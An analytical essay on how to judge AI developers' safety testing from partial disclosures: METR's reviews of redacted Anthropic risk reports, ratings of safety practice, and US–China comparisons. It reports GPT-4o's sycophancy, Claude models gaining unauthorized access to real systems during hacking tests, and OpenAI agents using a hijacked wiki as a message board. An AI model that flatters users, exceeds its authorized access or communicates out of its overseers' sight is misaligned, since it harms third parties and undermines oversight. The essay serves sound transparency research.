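On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company said the next day, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term user feedback.

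Three days later, OpenAI described the pre-launch testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well on the company's standard question sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some had said that this one "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It launched the update because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

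The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers' impressions. Someone who knew only that the update had failed might have guessed that nobody at the company had noticed anything wrong. The second account makes OpenAI's judgment look worse and its testers look better.

Publishing the test scores on launch day would not have helped much, because the scores were good and would have reassured readers. The only warning was a vague remark from a few employees, and system cards seldom include such remarks.

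The second account also showed that some tests had little influence on launches. OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, and it promised to let such problems block future launches. A published score doesn't show whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

This case became public because the testers' unease turned out to be justified. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account describes testers' reactions to only one of them. If testers had also felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, OpenAI would have had no reason to mention it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often such unease is justified, or whether the company was unreasonable to discount it in this case.

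### Incidents in the test logs

Companies sometimes don't know about results in their own unpublished test records. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during hacking tests. According to the tests' instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test.

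*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic staff found transcripts that the earlier search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The record had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. A rule requiring the company to publish every result it knew about would not have revealed the incident sooner, because staff learned of it only while preparing for an outside reviewer.

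Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then used Claude to review those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The fourth incident made Anthropic's first search look careless, but the wider search made its testing as a whole look somewhat better. How much better depends on how many incidents the wider search would miss. The wider search found all four known cases, but this is weak evidence that it misses few, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew about those four when it designed the search.

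Anthropic has given different explanations of the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarizing a critic's complaints, reports that the company called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two problems in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second explanation is worse for Anthropic because correcting a network setting would not change a model's tendencies.

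On August 4, UK AISI, a government tester, reported a similar incident in its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this case, the institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, a practice it has since ended.

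The institute published a report that reflected badly on its own precautions as well as on Anthropic's model. An agency that published only what suited it would probably have left this out, although the involvement of outsiders may have made that difficult.

OpenAI seems to have been slower to disclose a comparable incident. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that the company apparently knew about this many months before it became public in September. OpenAI was already answering questions about another incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the British government what developers had to report after such an incident and whether the rules were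 adequate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It removes some passages before publishing the reports. METR has read fuller versions of several reports, so its reviews allow an unusually direct comparison of a company's public and private arguments.

The early comparisons were favorable to Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had drafts with and without the redactions, so it could see what was withheld from other readers. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR (2026) also saw redacted passages when it reviewed a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. The redactions in these two reports do not seem to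 have hidden anything that would have changed their conclusions.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

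A company can therefore reach the right conclusion about a risk without enough evidence to support it. Readers needed to see both METR's agreement with the conclusion and the criticism of the evidence, because the criticism alone might have made them think that the model was dangerous.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined its argument that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophic harm in their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. Models will probably become more capable, so this reassurance is more temporary than one based on better safeguards, which may last. METR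 also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had withheld from the public version. This is the clearest case in which withheld safety evidence made a developer look worse. Readers know to lower their opinion of the monitoring, but they can't tell how far without seeing the examples.

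Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no cuts, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. Anthropic therefore let METR publish an unfavorable judgment about evidence that it was still withholding. The review was fairly light because METR worked only from the internal version of the report and could not inspect the systems described in it.

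Anthropic also had one of its Claude models review the same section and published the output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review criticized the company for removing all mention of an incident that was especially informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account. A model's opinion of its own developer is weak evidence, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair, which is stronger evidence. The review also showed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level, which developers rarely reveal.

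### Two versions of an estimate

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

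METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was close to two or much lower, such as 1.2.

The private version gave reasons to expect a lower figure as well as a higher one, so publishing it would not simply have made Anthropic look worse. It would have shown that the company could not rule out a speedup factor above two. Competition seems a poor reason to withhold this, because a rival that already knew the speedup was below two would gain little from learning that it was close to two.

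METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The two judgments are consistent, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

### Conclusions without the evidence

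That review was part of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

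Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the argument is hidden.

METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Such statements burden the companies very little, and they let readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

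Readers have to take much of the Anthropic study on trust. The published benchmark scores imply an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR also used the redacted evidence to reach its overall judgment, and acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A different reviewer might have reached a different conclusion from the same files.

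Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be trusted in this way. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It also disclosed that during the Anthropic study, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

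These are real conflicts, and an accounting firm would probably have to avoid some of them. But METR took no payment for the study apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and several of its reviews have been unflattering. Still, the published reviews don't settle the question. Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself said criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped one planned part of the study, a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, so outsiders can't say what that check would have shown.

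Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection that would apply even to a reviewer with no conflicts of interest. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because there are agreed rules for what accounts should contain. AI researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so a reviewer has to rely on judgment, and other researchers can't improve on that judgment without seeing the evidence. Cotra thinks the field can't develop proper standards if only the reviewer sees the evidence.

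This argument is convincing for evidence that is open to interpretation, which, according to METR, includes much of what Anthropic withheld. It matters less for simple facts, such as METR's finding that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. METR could establish that without an agreed theory of risk, and readers can reasonably believe the finding without seeing the survey.

### Parliament's request for the full report

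Attempts to force disclosure have so far revealed less than invited reviews. In the United States, the lawsuit over the AI testing framework has not produced the key documents. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 asking for an unredacted copy of METR's study. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company a week to provide it or explain each redaction.

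White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter on December 4. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers' work. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Anthropic did not give a reason for each cut.

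Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a good reason not to publish the material didn't justify withholding it from a committee. This seems right about the reason Anthropic gave, because a confidential copy would help other developers only if someone leaked it, and the committee could reduce that risk by reading it under supervision.

Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That claim is harder to judge because Amodei has called for the industry to slow down. If the redacted details would help other developers move faster, withholding them serves both that aim and Anthropic's commercial interests. A confidential reading might show whether the passages contain anything a competitor could use, but it could not reveal the company's motives.

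## How to judge a company or a country from incomplete evidence

Byrne's committee could at least ask Anthropic for the missing pages, but most customers, researchers and officials have to judge a developer from what is already public, which for many developers is very little. How much they can infer depends on how often that developer publishes its tests.

### What silence is worth

Suppose 200 developers release models, and half of them test whether their model could help someone make a nerve agent. If 90% of the testers publish their results, ten stay silent, along with the 100 developers that never ran a test. The chance that a silent developer ran the test is then 10 in 110, or about 9%. If only 10% of the testers publish, 90 stay silent, and the chance rises to 90 in 190, or about 47%.

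The lack of a published test is stronger evidence that a developer didn't run one if the developer usually publishes its tests. If p is the chance that a developer would publish a test it had completed, finding no published test multiplies the odds that it ran the test by (1 − p). Someone who already thought a test 80% likely, perhaps because the company has a large safety team, would lower that estimate to 29% if the company publishes 90% of its tests, but only to 78% if it publishes 10%.

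For a particular reader, p also includes the chance of finding the result, which is lower for someone who searches only in English.

Repeated silence is harder to interpret. If a developer with a p of 10% decided separately whether to publish for each of ten models and published nothing, the chance that it tests its models would fall from 50% to about 26%. But if the developer decided once, years ago, never to publish safety results, ten silences are hardly more informative than one.

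The value of p also varies by subject within one company. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomized uplift trial, which compares people working with and without a model's help, in any OpenAI system card since the one for GPT-5. These trials are expensive and impressive, and OpenAI publishes long cards, so it would probably have mentioned any it ran. The omission is fairly good evidence that it ran none. The evidence is more direct for Anthropic, which listed the kinds of biology test it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Uplift trials were not among them, although Anthropic had run two for the previous version.

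DeepSeek is at the other extreme. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly finished evaluating frontier risks and kept the results private. The Post relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment. Suppose a reader put the chance of such an evaluation at 47% before seeing the report, and thinks a report like this is five times as likely to appear if the evaluation took place as if it did not. The chance then rises to about 82%. The factor of five is a guess, but even a weak positive report can outweigh silence from a company that seldom publishes.

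A developer's failure to publish a test can also be evidence about the result. Suppose a fifth of a developer's test results are worrying, and it publishes 90% of its reassuring results but only 30% of its worrying ones. Out of 100 tests, it hides eight reassuring results and 14 worrying ones, so 64% of its hidden results are worrying. If it published only a tenth as many of each kind, 21% of its hidden results would be worrying, close to the 20% for all its tests. Readers therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a normally open company leaves out a test it is known to have run, but they can infer almost nothing from the same omission by a secretive company.

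### Bounds on unseen results

Readers sometimes know how many tests a developer ran but have seen only a few of the results. Suppose a developer completed 40 tests and published six results, two of them worrying. Without an assumption about the 34 unpublished results, the true share of worrying results could be anywhere from 5% (2 in 40), if all 34 were reassuring, to 90% (36 in 40), if all 34 were worrying.

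The published share, 2 in 6, is about 33%. Readers can treat that as an estimate for all 40 tests only if they assume the developer chose the six without regard to their results. Even then, six tests are so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 70%.

A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If readers are confident only that the developer is no more willing to publish worrying results than reassuring ones, the true share of worrying results must be between 33% and 90%. For a critic who prefers to publish worrying results, the same reasoning gives a range of 5% to 33%. Readers need to know only which kind of result the publisher prefers, which is usually easier to judge than how strong the preference is.

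An outside reviewer can narrow the range without publishing anything confidential. If a trustworthy reviewer read the 34 unpublished results and reported that no more than eight were worrying, the upper limit would fall from 90% to 25%.

Bounds also show when it is too early to compare developers. Suppose a second developer ran 40 tests and published 30, nine of them worrying. The published shares are similar, at 33% for the first developer and 30% for the second. But the second developer's true share must be between 23% and 48%, while the first's could be as high as 90%. Readers can't tell which developer had a higher share of worrying results, but they can rule out a very high share only for the second.

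These calculations need the total number of tests, which developers almost never give. NIST gave a total for CAISI but did not say what it counted. Without a total, two worrying results among six published ones show only that at least two tests went badly and at least four went well.

### How ratings treat missing evidence

Organizations that rate AI companies have to decide how to treat missing evidence. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, under 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and could give each indicator as much weight as they liked. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's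 overall score.

The other major rating covers only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

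| Company | Safety Index, overall (out of 4.3) | Safety Index, risk assessment | Framework rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | Not rated |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Not rated |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated |

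Information sharing is one of the index's six domains, so it directly accounts for a sixth of the overall score. Going by the published letter grades, leaving it out would not change the order of the top four companies. But openness also affects scores in the other domains. For example, one risk assessment indicator covers how clearly a company explains the techniques it uses to bring out a model's full abilities. For most of the other indicators, the reviewers could give credit only for practices they could find out about.

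The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grades come close to treating silence as failure, though the institute has no such rule. Its evidence sheets for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral list all five kinds of dangerous-capability evaluation as "Not Mentioned", and all three companies got an F. xAI published some results, which one reviewer thought had "gaping holes", and got a D-. A single omission lowers a grade less when a company has disclosed other evidence. None of the nine companies mentioned an independent review of its safety evaluations, yet three got a C+. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor practice.

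Z.ai answered the survey but got an F for risk assessment, the same grade as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not answer. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any outside testing before it released GLM-5. This seems to conflict with its earlier statement that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before a release. Z.ai may think of those services as tools for its own staff, or it may have changed its practice.

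Stelling and colleagues apply a stricter rule. A criterion that a framework does not mention scores 0%, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. They scored only the framework and did not look at system cards or research papers, so a company could run an excellent test, publish it in full and get no credit because its framework never promised that test.

The ranking left out companies with no framework instead of giving them a zero. These included Mistral and Z.ai, which had promised to publish frameworks, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had made no such promise. The lowest score, 8%, went to Cohere, which did publish a framework. Someone who saw only the ranking might think worse of Cohere than of Mistral, which had broken its promise.

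The two ratings also disagree. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the index but a point behind it on frameworks. Meta scores higher there because its framework describes threats in more detail, while Google's relies more on discretionary wording. The raters measured different things, so the disagreement doesn't show that either made a mistake. The framework scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the framework rating, has a possible conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

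### Whether silence should score zero

The best argument for scoring silence as zero is that nobody can check claims about secret work. If raters gave credit for such claims, any company could say it had run excellent tests. Scoring silence as zero also encourages disclosure. Suppose five developers would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 if they disclosed everything. If raters gave silent developers 50, the two worst would score higher by staying silent, whereas if raters gave them zero, even the worst would gain by disclosing.

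Stelling and colleagues defend their version of the rule on similar grounds. They accept that it may underrate a company with strong private practices, but they chose criteria they think companies should document publicly. Detailed promises can create legal liability, which they see as part of the frameworks' purpose.

Ratings encourage disclosure only if a company cares more about its rating than about the risks of disclosure. Chang and Hsiao report that Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, told the Post that American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising. Chinese companies tend to avoid publicizing risks because a model that looks risky may have trouble with regulators and investors. A failing grade from an American nonprofit is unlikely to outweigh those concerns. The prestige of a scientific journal might be a stronger incentive. DeepSeek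 published safety results in *Nature*, including a finding that its R1 model was "relatively unsafe" without external controls. tech360.tv quotes Fang Liang's view that this could encourage other Chinese companies to be more open if they want to appear in leading journals.

The main objection to the zero rule is that it measures disclosure, so it can misrank companies on safety. A company that ran 50 careful tests in private would score below one that ran five poor tests and published them all.

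The index shows some sign of this. Its grades for current harms depend less on what companies disclose, because outsiders can run benchmarks on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- in that domain, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F, although both did worse than Meta and xAI on risk assessment. This is only suggestive, because the current harms domain also covers scandals and military work, which lowered some American companies' grades. A model can also do well on benchmarks even if its developer never tested it for dangerous capabilities.

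The zero rule seems suited to measuring how much the public can rely on a company's safety work, but not how much work the company does. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* avoids this confusion because it is meant to measure transparency. DeepSeek scored zero on one question for not naming its main public datasets, and nobody would take that to mean it had used no data.

Raters who want to measure safety could publish a range. Suppose a rating has 100 equally weighted items, and a company discloses information on 40 of them and earns credit for 30. If undisclosed items count as zero, the company scores 30, but its true score could be anywhere from 30 to 90. Publishing both numbers would preserve the incentive to disclose, because a company could raise the lower number only by disclosing more.

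### Two companies with the same grade

A single grade combines four questions that readers need answered separately: whether a company ran a test, whether the test was competent, what it found, and whether the result changed a decision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C+ for risk assessment, based on the evidence for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their records differ on all four questions.

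Both companies tested for help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research and signs of misalignment. Google also studied manipulation. Compared with a non-AI baseline, Gemini raised the odds of changing people's beliefs by a factor of up to 3.6, about the same as its predecessor. The Future of Life Institute found no manipulation test in OpenAI's card. Because OpenAI publishes so much, a missing test would usually suggest that it didn't run one. That evidence is weaker here because OpenAI had not promised to track manipulation, so it had less reason to report a test of it. Stelling and colleagues found that Google's framework was the only one of the 12 to cover manipulation along with the other main risks.

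OpenAI makes it easier than Google does to judge whether its tests were competent. For one set of questions on fixing laboratory experiments, OpenAI gave the number of protocols (52), the number of experts who took the test (12) and the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (36.4%). Google referred readers to its report on the previous model for many details. Google also left out two of the seven tasks in a benchmark of AI research because they needed internet access.

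OpenAI and Google also differed in the versions they tested. OpenAI released the version it had used in its final round of safety tests. Google changed its model after its final round, though it described the changes. Both companies gave outside testers continuous access for up to three weeks. OpenAI offered some of them a version without refusal training, while the most Google offered was a model with its safety filters off. OpenAI's arrangement was better suited to measuring what the model could do. Readers therefore have less evidence that Google's tests were good, though this doesn't prove they were worse than OpenAI's.

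OpenAI's and Google's findings are hard to compare because each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and hacking, one level below "Critical". Gemini stayed below Google's alert threshold for biology. It reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the more serious level above it. These results don't show that Gemini is safer in biology. Comparing the models would require running the same test on both under the same conditions.

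The effect of testing on decisions is the hardest to see. OpenAI's "High" classification required extra safeguards, so its test results affected how it released the model. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff, so the completed outside results could not have affected the decision to start that use. Google did not say when its outside tests took place.

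The institute also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread. It made no such recommendation to Google, whose outside tests may have finished just as late. OpenAI drew the criticism after disclosing its timing, which Google had not done. The fairer conclusion is that OpenAI's timing was poor and Google's is unknown.

### The United States and China

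Comparing two countries is harder because each has many testers with different publishing habits. A country's average also hides large differences between its companies. The top four companies in the index are American, but xAI, also American, scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba.

The evidence that companies test for dangerous capabilities is much stronger for US companies than for Chinese ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all describe such tests in detail. The three Chinese companies in the index had disclosed almost none by June 2026, although DeepSeek later commissioned the assessment by Concordia AI. Because Chinese developers so rarely publish, a company's lack of disclosure should only slightly lower a reader's estimate of the chance that it runs these tests.

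The rules are better evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or specifies how to assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the possible dangers of large models, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. American federal law doesn't require tests for frontier risks either, but the leading American companies have made public promises that they would be embarrassed to break. These companies likely test more for catastrophic risks than their Chinese counterparts do, though this is far from certain.

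Readers can judge the competence of some Chinese testing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers seven areas of risk. For each, it analyzes where a model would operate, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. Other researchers can criticize that method, but they can't do the same for DeepSeek's reported evaluation because its scope and timing are unknown. Chang and Hsiao describe it as covering risks to "public safety and social stability". In China, "social stability" could include political content, so part of the evaluation may have resembled the content-security testing that companies already have to do.

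American companies explain their methods much better. Readers can see that Anthropic and OpenAI chose sensible tests, but without independent reviews, they mostly have to trust that the companies ran them properly.

Published findings are lopsided. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the models it tested, Chinese or Western, had crossed its red lines. In a recent report, CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. NIST explains that CAISI's recent reports are about Chinese models partly because the president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of them. A count of published weaknesses by country would therefore partly reflect that instruction.

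The best way around incomplete evidence is for one tester to run the same tests on both countries' models and publish every model's results. Concordia AI's monitoring platform does roughly this. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Some evidence suggests that American officials' concern about dangerous capabilities has affected releases. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, but at the government's request it limited access to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess the model. The public launch followed on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about hacking. The GPT-5.6 episode shows that officials could delay a launch to make time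 for testing, but outsiders can't tell whether the results mattered because they don't know whether OpenAI changed anything in those 13 days.

No Chinese company is publicly known to have delayed or canceled a model because of a test for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks. This is weak evidence that none has, since a company that kept the test private would probably keep the reason for a delay private too.

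The public record is strong evidence that leading American companies document their dangerous-capability evaluations better than Chinese companies do, and moderate evidence that the American companies run more of these evaluations. It can't show which government's testing is better, because the American government keeps most of its results on American models secret and the Chinese government publishes few results of any kind.

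### Two opposite errors

It is a common error to assume that a company or country that hasn't published safety evaluations hasn't done any. Someone who assumed that DeepSeek had never evaluated frontier risks, for example, would probably have been wrong. The error is most tempting with companies and countries that publish little, even though a lack of published evaluations is the weakest evidence that they haven't tested.

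The opposite error is to credit secret work on trust. The Post's report, for example, doesn't establish that DeepSeek takes frontier risks seriously and handles them well. A reader might be 82% sure that the reported evaluation took place, and give even odds that it was competent if so and even odds that a competent evaluation influenced a decision. For that reader, the chance that DeepSeek ran a competent evaluation and acted on it is only about 20%. Readers can make the same error with governments, whose classified tests can sound more rigorous than anything public. Officials may have excellent evidence, but readers can't judge it without seeing it.

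Which error is worse depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a chatbot can reasonably reject a model whose developer has published no safety results, even if the developer probably ran some tests, because other models are available and the hospital would be responsible for any harm. A diplomat preparing for talks with China has more to lose by assuming that developers who publish no results ran no tests. If Chinese developers have private results on biological risks, a diplomat who makes that assumption may never ask to see them.
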